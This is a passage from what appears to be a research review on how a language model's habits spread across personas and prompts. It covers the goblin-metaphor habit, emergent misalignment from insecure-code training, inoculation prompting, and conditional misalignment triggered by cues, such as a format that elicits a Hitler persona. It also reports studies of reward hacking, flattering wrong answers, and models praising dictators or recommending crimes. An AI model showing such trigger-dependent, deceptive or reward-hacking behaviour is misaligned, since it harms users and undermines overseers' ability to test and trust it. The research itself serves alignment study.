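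Recordings from Glasgow show more clearly how a new form can become common in a marked style of speech while it is still rare in casual talk. Stuart-Smith, in *Bridging the gap(s)*, describes two pronunciations associated with London that were entering the speech of working-class Glasgow teenagers: "f" for the "th" in "think", and "v" for the "th" in "brother". The teenagers read word lists aloud and chatted with a friend. They used the new forms more when reading, although reading aloud usually makes people's pronunciation more standard. In 1997 the "v" never occurred in conversation and only rarely in the word lists. By 2003 it made up about 20% of cases in the lists but occurred only a handful of times in conversation. The teenagers laughed and commented as they read, and Stuart-Smith thinks they were performing their identities for the fieldworker.

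Competition from local forms also slowed the change. Many Glaswegians already say "I hink" for "I think", but this "h" cannot occur at the end of a word. The new "f" for "th" was most common at the ends of words, where it did not compete with the local "h".

It is less clear how much lasting boundaries depend on such social judgements. People talk mostly to those around them and adjust their speech to match, and this may be enough to keep neighbouring dialects distinct. *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps* (2026) uses survey data alone to recover a long-known American dialect boundary, between people who call a woodlouse a "roly poly" and people who call it a "pill bug". Its model provides a baseline for judging whether identity, prestige and stigma are also necessary, but does not rule them out. According to the study, demographic pressure can also make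 a form less common even while people value it as a mark of identity.

### Which steps a model could share

The first step can also happen in a model, because developers can create a marked register with a prompt and reward new forms within it. The second step can begin too, because pretraining links words to the kinds of people who use them. But when a reward model scores an answer that uses "goblin" as "playful", the score is not based on that link, whereas people would value the word for it.

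Uptake by outsiders has no real counterpart within a single round of training, because no persona adopts a word in order to seem like another persona. This difference matters less if people seldom adopt forms for that reason either. *The Social Dynamics of Language Change in Online Networks* (2016) treats as an open question whether covert prestige, the positive value of nonstandard speech, affects the adoption of new forms. People who explain their speech by their local identity may be rationalising it afterwards. Among teenagers in Glasgow, positive attitudes to London had little or no connection with the use of London pronunciations, and the teenagers found it very difficult to imitate characters from *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London, when asked. Liking the programme and its characters did predict use of the new forms, though for the "v" pronunciation this result depended on one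 unusually innovative speaker.

Stewart and Eisenstein's findings apply only partly to language models. A goblin metaphor suits almost any nuisance, so it has the flexibility that helped words last on Reddit. A developer could measure linguistic dissemination in a model's rollouts to find such words early. But a large enough reward in training could make a word common even if it fitted only one kind of sentence.

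To look for bleaching in a model, one can express the link between a form and its source as a ratio:

*A* = rate of the form in the source persona / rate in other personas

At *A* = 1 the form gives no clue to its source, so bleaching would lower *A* towards 1. OpenAI's goblin figures show no such fall up to GPT-5.4. *A* stayed almost level during the training that OpenAI tracked, and in production it apparently rose from roughly 3 under GPT-5.2 to 78 under GPT-5.4. Goblins became more common outside Nerdy while also becoming a much stronger sign of Nerdy, unlike "lady pond", whose link to Bravo weakened as it spread.

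The best argument that language models have a counterpart to bleaching is that developers reuse models' answers as training examples. Suppose a developer adds an answer written under the Nerdy prompt to a general training set but leaves out the prompt. The next model then learns the goblin metaphor in an ordinary setting, much as a Twitter user might learn "lady pond" from a friend who never mentions Bravo. Such examples would weaken the link between goblins and nerdiness and make goblins more likely elsewhere, as one would expect from Squires's argument. This may have happened with GPT-5.5, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the goblins in its training examples came from Nerdy answers.

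The best argument against applying the idea of bleaching to models is that bleaching removes an obstacle a model may not have. A person who would be embarrassed to sound like a Bravo fan can use "lady pond" once the phrase loses that association. A model feels no such embarrassment, and training can make a word more common in every persona while its association remains intact. Any later fall in *A* would then be a by-product of the spread, and "bleaching" would mean the same thing as "leakage".

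The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues suggests a way to test these views against each other. If goblin metaphors still signal a whimsical character, training on them should make the assistant more whimsical in other ways too. If sober characters also use them, the same training should add goblin metaphors and little else. A developer could take two copies of a model, train one on sober answers that contain goblin metaphors, and then train both on the same whimsical goblin answers under one persona's prompt. If other whimsical traits increased less in the copy first trained on sober answers, the word would have lost an association that affected training. Squires also claims that bleaching helps a form spread. Support for that claim would also require goblin metaphors to spread to new personas faster in that copy during the shared training.

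## Why training under one persona changes the others

All of a model's personas share one set of weights, so training under one prompt can change the model's answers under any other. This broadly explains why habits spread from one persona to another, but not why many of them appear mostly under the prompt where the model learned them.

### How one training step reaches another prompt

Suppose a training step makes an answer *y* to a question *x* more probable under system prompt *c*. The step moves every weight slightly in whichever direction raises the logarithm of that probability. It also affects other answers. For an answer *y*′ to a question *x*′ under another prompt *c*′, the change is approximately

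Δ log π_θ(*y*′ | *x*′, *c*′) ≈ η · [∇ log π_θ(*y*′ | *x*′, *c*′) · ∇ log π_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*)]

where η is the size of the step. Each ∇ is a list with one number per weight, showing how strongly that weight affects the answer's log-probability. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the product in brackets. If the two answers depend on different weights, the product is near zero and the step leaves the second persona alone. If they depend on the same weights in the same way, the habit grows under both prompts.

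Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of an answer containing a goblin metaphor, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), are the sum of a term shared by all personas and a term specific to each. The Nerdy and Default personas both start at −6, or about 0.25% of answers. Training under Nerdy raises the shared term and Nerdy's own term equally, because both affect Nerdy's answers equally. If each term rises by 1, Nerdy rises to −4, or 1.8% of answers, and Default rises to −5, or 0.7%, even though the model was not trained under Default.

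The personas inside a language model seem to overlap in part. *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) isolates the part of a network that supports each persona, and the parts for a power-seeking and a wealth-seeking character overlap moderately. How far a behaviour spreads also depends on which weights training changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned only a model's later layers, the model still learned unsafe behaviour on the trained topic but showed less of it on other topics.

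### The default persona as the shared part

In Zhao and colleagues' Persona Hierarchy Model, the personas share a default persona. They predict that a habit spreads further when the training prompt evokes a persona close to the default.

A small experiment motivated the idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt, which raised acceptance from 0% to 100%. A system prompt demanding refusal lowered the trained model's acceptance only to 26.2%, though the same prompt kept the untrained model at 0%. A prompt ordering the untrained model to accept everything raised its acceptance only to 76.1%. In both cases, the model's default behaviour partly survived a contrary instruction.

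For the main test, they used supervised fine-tuning to teach four habits to Qwen3-4B and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The habits were mentioning goblins, keeping mathematical reasoning short, praising a user's solution (which at test time was wrong), and reward hacking, which meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained a separate copy of each model for every combination of habit and system prompt, and with 15 prompts this made 120 models. The prompts ranged from "You are a helpful assistant" to an angel, a secretary and an artificial creature made by alchemists. The examples for each habit were the same under every prompt, so differences in how a habit spread came from the prompt.

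Their measure of confinement is narrowness:

*N*(*c*) = *B*(*c*; *c*) − average of *B*(*c*′; *c*) over the other prompts *c*′

*B*(*c*′; *c*) is how often the habit appears under prompt *c*′ after training under prompt *c*. The average leaves out prompts that ask for the habit. For example, after goblin training under the helpful-assistant prompt, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, so its narrowness was 16.6 percentage points. A low value indicates spread only if the model learned the habit. Narrowness is also a poor measure for rare habits. If goblins appeared in 1% of answers under the training prompt and 0.01% under the others, narrowness would be only 0.99 points despite the hundredfold difference.

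To predict narrowness, Zhao and colleagues calculated a persona vector for each prompt before any fine-tuning. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers placed the same 10,000 web texts after each prompt, recorded the activations at the last token of the input and averaged them. Averaging over so many texts removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves the effect of the prompt. The distance of a prompt *c* from the default prompt *c*₀ is then

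*d*(*c*) = average over middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(*c*), μ(*c*₀))]

where μ is the persona vector at a given layer. The distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and grows as they diverge.

Prompts further from the default produced narrower habits. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four habits, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Rank correlations were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47. Distance can therefore help a developer guess which of several prompts will confine a habit best. However, the strength of the relationship varied between habits, and Zhao and colleagues warn against using distance to estimate how far a particular habit will spread.

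The distance may not measure persona at all, since the researchers' list of prompts includes a string of random tokens, which describes no character but still has a "persona vector". A separate experiment gives better evidence that character matters. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under four unusual system messages. With ordinary training, a character confined the behaviour much more than arbitrary strings did. Narrowness was 39.3 points for the alchemists' creature, 20.5 for a date in 2031, 11.4 for a random code and 8.2 for a session number.

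### Where the model stores a habit that spreads

Activation patching shows which parts of the input a habit depends on. Zhao and colleagues gave a trained model and its untrained original the same input, then replaced some of the trained model's activations with the original's. If the habit weakened, the replaced activations had been helping to produce it. The researchers patched two parts of the input. The first was the system prompt and the marker that opens the user's turn. The second was the assistant header, a few tokens after the question that mark where the answer begins. These tokens are the same under every system prompt.

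For both goblins and reward hacking, habits that stayed narrow depended more on the system prompt, and those that spread depended more on the header. In a model that had learned reward hacking under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the header at a single layer cut the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the header may carry the influence of the default persona. It could also carry something less like a persona, such as a general routine for starting an answer, and a habit attached to that routine would spread too.

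### Earlier training makes later habits spread further

Two further experiments manipulated the relationship between a persona and the default. In the first, the researchers trained a model under the default prompt and then under one of three other prompts. When both stages taught the same habit, narrowness fell sharply, for example from 63.5 to 4.8 points for goblins. The table shows how often each habit appeared under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

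| Habit | Default prompt only | Another prompt only | Default, then another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Praising wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Narrowness dropped largely because the first stage had already taught the habit under the default prompt. However, the second stage then raised goblin mentions outside its own prompt by a further 21.6 points, whereas the same training on a fresh model barely changed them. Narrowness also fell when the two stages taught different habits. Goblin training under the default prompt cut the narrowness of later sycophancy training from 20.7 to 7.4 points, even though goblin examples don't teach flattery. The goblin training also moved the persona vectors of the other prompts closer to the default.

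The second experiment deliberately brought a persona closer to the default by training the model to respond to web texts under that persona's prompt as it would under the default. Habits the model then learned under that prompt spread further in all nine conditions. For reward hacking learned under a playful mentor's prompt, narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

Distance does not explain all of this. The playful mentor's distance fell by 94%, but the narrowness of goblin training fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. In a control, the researchers trained one unrelated persona to answer like another, which left the mentor's distance nearly unchanged. Sycophancy training under the mentor's prompt still became 9 points less narrow and reward hacking training 7.5 points more narrow, so differences of that size may mean little. A simpler possible explanation for the main result is that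 a model trained to answer as usual under the mentor's prompt has learned to ignore the prompt, and would then be less likely to tie a new habit to it. Still, a training penalty that preserves the default persona's answers did keep habits local, as the Persona Hierarchy Model predicts.

The playful mentor's prompt is the description that OpenAI used for Nerdy. In the laboratory, a fresh model trained under this prompt on answers full of goblins mentioned them mostly when given the same prompt, while OpenAI saw mentions rise in nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two-stage results offer one explanation, since a commercial model is trained extensively as an ordinary assistant. The difference could also arise because the laboratory models learned from example answers, while OpenAI's learned from rewards. Zhao and colleagues studied only fixed system prompts and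 leave open whether the same relationship holds when a long conversation or a document sets the context.

### Emergent misalignment

Those experiments kept the lesson the same and varied the prompt. Research on emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples, mostly varies the lesson and tests the default persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. The models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the examples presented the same code as material for a security course, they no longer suggested an assistant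 that harms its users, and most of the effect disappeared.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model, trained only to give wrong advice about cars, proposed a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when a user wanted quick money (OpenAI, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025). Reinforcement learning also produced the effect. A reward conveys far less information than an example answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that training draws on a representation the model already has.

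Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues compared the features before and after the harmful training and, out of 2.1 million, selected the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. They then added each one to the original model's activations to see which caused misaligned answers. Ten stood out, and the strongest of these, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

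This fits the persona selection model, in which strengthening a villain persona makes bad car advice more probable and also strengthens the villain's other traits. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models, where harmful training also weakened features connected with the assistant's identity. However, the villain is not a single character, since several of the ten features in GPT-4o concern sarcasm and none of the misaligned models behaved exactly as any one feature would produce.

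Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code, overlapped far more than expected by chance. Removing this shared component throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared because the model had learned nothing that could spread.

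Differences in style, such as formal versus casual, overlapped across subjects even more than differences in character did. A playful tone may therefore spread especially easily from one subject to another.

Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that the model acquires a general evil persona (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). They used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training example. After harmful training, closer questions drew more malicious answers, with an average rank correlation between distance and maliciousness of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that were only prompted to be evil showed no such pattern on average. Rewriting the training data in a different format, for instance turning bad advice into code, cut misalignment by about half.

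The comparison with the evil prompt is weaker than the average correlation suggests. The correlations for the prompted models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and on one of the four models the prompt produced the same pattern as the training. The results are also compatible with a change of persona that some questions bring out more than others. Li and colleagues do establish that harmful training affects some conversations much more than others, and that similarity to the training data predicts which ones.

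If their result also holds for personas, habits may leak by a different route from the one in the Persona Hierarchy Model. A habit should spread from Nerdy to other playful personas because they are similar, without having to become common in the default. OpenAI's figures seem to fit this better, since goblin mentions grew faster under Quirky and Friendly than under Default. Zhao and colleagues evaluated each trained model under many prompts, so their data could show whether habits appear more often under prompts similar to the training prompt. Narrowness averages over those prompts, which hides any such pattern.

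### A changed default or failing boundaries

Harmful training can also affect many contexts by damaging the model's ability to play distinct characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that this happens alongside any change in the default persona. One can look for the damage in characters that the training did not involve. A model playing a Himalayan tour guide, for example, should become cruder and less consistent if the ability has deteriorated. If only the default persona has changed, it should still answer as a tour guide would, and give similar answers each time.

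In one study, four models played 100 characters and answered 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. The study compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and on secure code. GPT-4o chose the ends of the scale in 19% of answers originally, 48% after secure training and 73% after insecure training. Consistency, measured as the inverse of the average spread among repeated answers, fell by an average of 75% across the four models after insecure training and 60% after secure training, so most of the instability came from fine-tuning in general. The rest is hard to explain by a loss of general ability, because the models did about as well as before on a broad test of knowledge.

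However, the characters' average answers moved further apart, by 70% on Costa and Vicente's measure, because more of the answers were extreme. "Collapse" here means that the model plays characters more crudely, not that they merge into one. If a habit spread because the boundaries between personas had failed, one would expect its rates under different personas to converge, but this study did not test that.

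Costa and Vicente also examined activations in one of the models, Qwen3-235B, as it took on 1,000 characters. They calculated the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the amount of variation among characters along one direction. If the variation is spread evenly over ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it all lies along one, the ratio is 1. Shifting every character equally towards villainy would leave the ratio unchanged. In the final layer, it fell by 10.5% after insecure training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure training. Averaged over all layers, the difference between the two was only half a point, and each kind of training had a single run, so this is slender evidence of damage.

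Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, which suggests that the model's default persona has changed. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which almost eliminated the misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. So little training on such narrow material seems unlikely to rebuild a damaged ability to tell characters apart, but it could plausibly restore the usual assistant. Repeating the moral questionnaire after this retraining would test the idea directly. If the characters were still crude and inconsistent once the assistant behaved well, the two kinds of change would be separable. Costa and Vicente propose the opposite experiment, in which harmful training includes an extra objective that preserves the characters' original answers. If the assistant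 still became harmful, that would show the default persona can change without the characters collapsing.

A changed default is also different from temporary role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared the two using truth probes, simple classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures raised the score of false beliefs from the figures' own time by only 0.05, although the model stayed in character almost perfectly. Emergent misalignment raised the score of falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the misaligned model also stood by false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the role-playing model.

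The comparison uses different statements for the two kinds of training, and a probe may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than to whether it is true. The comparison still suggests that emergent misalignment is more than acting. Behaviour alone would not have shown this, because a more intensive form of character training made the model defend its false claims 62% of the time, slightly more often than the misaligned model did, but changed the probe's score less than half as much.

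### What personas share when they want different things

Personas can share internal features even when they behave in opposite ways. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how much it favoured each task. They then trained a probe to predict these preferences from the model's activations, using only data from the default assistant, and applied it to six prompted characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist.

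The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the sadist's preferences, even though those preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have failed on the sadist. Probes trained on any one of the seven personas predicted every other persona's preferences better than the similarity of their preferences would explain. The personas therefore seem to use partly the same internal signal for "I favour this", but apply it to different things.

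The signal also affects choices. When Gilg and colleagues strengthened it on one task and weakened it on the other, the average probability across the six characters of choosing the first task rose to about 95%. Reversing this lowered it to about 5%. In open-ended conversation, strengthening the signal made the sadist crueller but did not make the assistant cruel.

A habit could spread unevenly through a shared feature like this. If training under Nerdy attached the signal directly to goblins, every persona might come to favour them. If the training instead strengthened whatever the current persona already favours, goblins would increase under playful personas and might decrease under businesslike ones, as they did in ChatGPT. Nobody has looked for either change in a model with the goblin habit.

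It is less certain that personas share the signal when they are trained into the weights. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, to be a sadist, and probes barely transferred between the sadist and the default assistant. Training may have given the sadist a separate kind of preference, or larger models may represent personas more separately in general. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes did transfer to fine-tuned characters.

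The study also suggests that, for preferences at least, the default persona is one among several that share the same machinery. When probes trained on characters other than the assistant made mistakes, they leaned mostly towards the preferences of the character they were trained on. After the researchers allowed for that, the mathematician's preferences fitted the remaining errors slightly better than the assistant's did. If every character were the assistant with something added, the errors should have leaned towards the assistant's preferences. This does not refute the Persona Hierarchy Model, which concerns newly trained habits.

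## What ties a learned behaviour to its training context

Training can spread a habit across personas through the weights they share, but it can also tie the habit to the setting where the model learned it. Developers create such ties by accident when all their training examples share a feature, and recently they have also done so on purpose. The tie acts as a register boundary because the model shows the habit much less in settings that don't resemble the training examples.

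### How a fixed prompt confines a habit

Suppose a developer trains a model to answer in French and puts the same unrelated sentence about the planet Venus in the system prompt of every example. After training, the model may answer in French mainly when that sentence is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They define a behaviour as conditionalized to a pattern if the model shows it substantially more with that pattern than with a varied set of prompts that lack it.

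The earlier arithmetic for goblins also applies here. It treated the log-odds of a habit as a shared term plus a term for each prompt, and assumed that training raises both equally. Suppose French starts at log-odds of −6 under every prompt (0.25% of answers) and training raises it to +4 (98%) under the prompt about Venus. Half of that rise of 10 comes from the shared term, so without the Venus prompt French reaches only −1, or 27% of answers. A developer who tested the model without that prompt might conclude that much of the training had failed.

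Other recurring features, such as a stock phrase or a particular format, can tie a learned behaviour to its training context. Riché and Warncke found that training under one ordinary system prompt and testing under another was enough to reduce emergent misalignment.

### Inoculation prompting

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used a prompt to control which of two habits a model would keep. Their method is to ask for the unwanted trait during training, so that it appears less once the request is gone. The simplest experiment had four steps:

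1. They took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and in capital letters, keeping them correct.
2. They added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples.
4. They removed the prompt and tested the model on unrelated questions.

Without an added sentence in the training prompt, the model learned both to answer in Spanish and to write in capitals, and it did both on unrelated questions. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the prompt asked for capitals instead, the model spoke Spanish and almost never used capitals. The answers in the training data were the same in all three cases, so the differences came from one sentence in the prompt. In GPT-4.1, inoculating against Spanish in this way also weakened the learning of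 capitals, but this did not happen when Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

The method also works when the two habits never occur in the same answer. After training on a set of answers that was half Spanish and half French, GPT-4.1 used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When only the Spanish examples included a request for Spanish in training, the model reliably answered in French.

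Unlike a sentence about Venus, a request for Spanish already affects the untrained model's answers. In the invented example, suppose the request adds 8 to the log-odds of Spanish. Spanish then starts at +2 (88%) under the prompt and needs to rise by only 2 to reach +4. The shared term rises by 1, so without the prompt Spanish ends at −5, or 0.7% of answers. The request does not raise the starting log-odds of capitals, so they end at 27% without the prompt, like French after training with the sentence about Venus. They would have reached 98% if the developer had trained and tested the model with no system prompt. In this example, inoculation suppresses the unwanted trait, Spanish, strongly and the wanted one, capitals, moderately.

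Tan and colleagues similarly explain the effect by arguing that a prompt that makes a trait less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Two of their experiments support this. In one, they tried to prevent emergent misalignment from insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention them did not. In the other, they first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked about as well as asking for Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice had a weaker effect, which they could not explain.

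Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied the same method at the same time and adopted Tan and colleagues' name for it. In their experiments, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training were generally better at keeping the model from learning it. The correlation was noisy, and some prompts worked on a model without instruction training even though they had not drawn out the behaviour beforehand. Choosing a prompt can also be hard because models refuse some requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often failed to produce it, and that the best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villain.

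The most useful application so far is against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training sets that normally cause it. When the models were later used without the prompt, the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared, but narrow habits such as writing insecure code remained. The persona selection model would predict this, since a harmful answer is weak evidence of the assistant's character when the assistant has been told to be malicious.

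### How much of the effect is conditionalization

If a fixed prompt confines any habit to some extent, some of the success of inoculation may not depend on what the prompt asks for. Riché and Warncke tested this by repeating and extending seven experiments from the two original papers. They compared the usual inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, and with thousands of rephrasings that kept the meaning of the request but removed the fixed wording. If the wording had become the cue, rephrasing should make both the wanted and the unwanted trait spread more widely again, whereas the unwanted trait should stay rare if the request itself suppressed it.

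The effect of rephrasing a request varied between experiments. When the model learned to answer playfully and in French, a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Rephrasing the request restored most of the French but increased playfulness only slightly, which suggests that the request itself helped suppress playfulness. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, rephrasing brought back both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Rephrasing removed all of the protection against emergent misalignment in the insecure code experiment and most of it in the reward hacking experiment.

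Irrelevant prompts partly suppressed misalignment in several experiments but made writing in Spanish and in capitals spread further, so they do not reliably confine a behaviour to its training context. Some inoculation prompts asked for exactly what the training answers contained. A model that already gives bad medical advice on request has almost nothing left to learn from examples of it, so the training changes little overall, which can be mistaken for selective learning.

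Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect, and that how much it explains varies between experiments. This seems right, though their evidence is limited in places. They used fairly small models with one run per condition, and their repeat of a coding experiment was inconclusive. Rephrasing may also interfere with inoculation, so it cannot separate the two effects exactly.

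### Misbehaviour that returns with the old context

A model may show a learned behaviour only when prompts resemble those used in training, so a test without such prompts can miss it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for emergent misalignment of this kind. They examined three common remedies: mixing bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and reframing the bad behaviour as something the user wants, which includes inoculation. The table gives some of their results with cues such as a code-like answer format or a mention of teaching.

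| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers, prompts with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

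Misaligned answers still appeared with cues when only 5% of the training examples contained insecure code. Raising the share from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers with cues only from 22.3% to 25.0%. The cue can also be a topic. After training on a mixture in which a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish or seafood, GPT-4o answered the standard questions safely. When one of those questions mentioned a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

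The additive arithmetic may explain why mixing hides the problem. Helpful chats lower the shared term, but they contain no coding prompts, so they do not lower the term for the coding context. That term rises further until the model fits the insecure examples. Training on helpful chats afterwards probably works better because no insecure examples remain to strengthen the habit again.

Inoculated models behaved the same way. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under several harmless prompts, including some requests for honesty. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another experiment, 90 examples mixed into about 3,000 ordinary ones taught GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Hitler when a question used a particular format. Inoculation reduced the rate at which the model identified itself as Hitler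 in that format from 31% to almost zero in most runs. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Prompts that shared a few words with it also brought the persona back, even when they meant the opposite.

These triggers were hard to predict. Under one of the related prompts, copies of the model that differed only in random seed ranged from never identifying as Hitler to doing so in 90% of answers. A second inoculation prompt, worded differently, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The wording of an inoculation prompt can therefore affect how wide a range of contexts triggers the habit.

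Training a model on its own answers can weaken the link between a learned behaviour and the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under a prompt that asked for wrong answers. Under that prompt, the model later gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. When it had trained on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt no longer caused any misalignment. Training on its own answers helped Qwen3-32B only a little. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of misaligned answers fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers kept only the final answers and empty reasoning markers, so the content of the reasoning explains only a small part of the improvement.

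All these experiments used small-scale supervised fine-tuning, but developers have seen a similar boundary in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues describe earlier work at Anthropic in which models became broadly misaligned after learning to hack their rewards. Safety training on conversations reduced misalignment to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the models acted as agents. The difference between chatting and acting as an agent was enough to confine the misalignment to agent tasks, without a fixed prompt.

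### Why wording is a poor guide to the boundary

Tan and colleagues were surprised that a prompt about writing *secure* code could bring back misalignment in a model inoculated during training on insecure code. The model may represent the two prompts similarly, even though they mean opposite things to a person. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on two sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. They trained the models on five kinds of bad advice, always with the inoculation prompt about a malicious assistant. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with that prompt.

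For each test prompt *t*, they recorded the model's activations just before it began its answer and calculated

*a*(*t*) = average over questions *q* of cos(*h*(*q*, *t*), μ)

where *h*(*q*, *t*) is the list of activations for question *q* under prompt *t*, and μ is the average over the inoculated training examples. The score is close to 1 when the prompt puts the model in nearly the state it was in during training. For comparison, Kwon and colleagues used a separate model to measure how similar each prompt's text was to the inoculation prompt. The table shows how well each measure predicted the order of the prompts, from those that brought back the least of the behaviour to those that brought back the most.

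| Behaviour | Model | Correlation with internal similarity | Correlation with similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably failed for capitals because the test included prompts that forbade them, and a ban on capitals is worded much like a request for them. The advantage of internal similarity may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer of each model where it worked best and made no such adjustment to the text measure. They also did not test whether changing the activations changed the behaviour, so internal similarity may accompany the return of the behaviour without causing it.

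Zhao and colleagues' distance from the default persona also compares activations, but it predicts before training how far a habit will spread, whereas Kwon and colleagues' measure predicts after training which prompts will bring the habit back. A developer could use Kwon and colleagues' measure to rank thousands of prompts with little compute, then test the model's answers only under the highest-ranked ones.

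### Attempts at a cleaner boundary

Ordinary inoculation gives the model no examples of how to behave without the inoculation prompt. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) add a small set of clean examples, which contain the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. Their method, stratified inoculation, gives these examples varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, while all other examples carry the inoculation prompt. In the main tests, 5% of the available examples were clean, and the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of the training data.

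They tried this on six pairs of traits, such as French paired with capital letters, and technical vocabulary paired with harmful financial advice. In every pair, the unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the model kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the varied prompts mattered. The repetition reduced leakage about as much as using five to ten times as many distinct clean examples. Training entirely on clean examples still gave less leakage overall.

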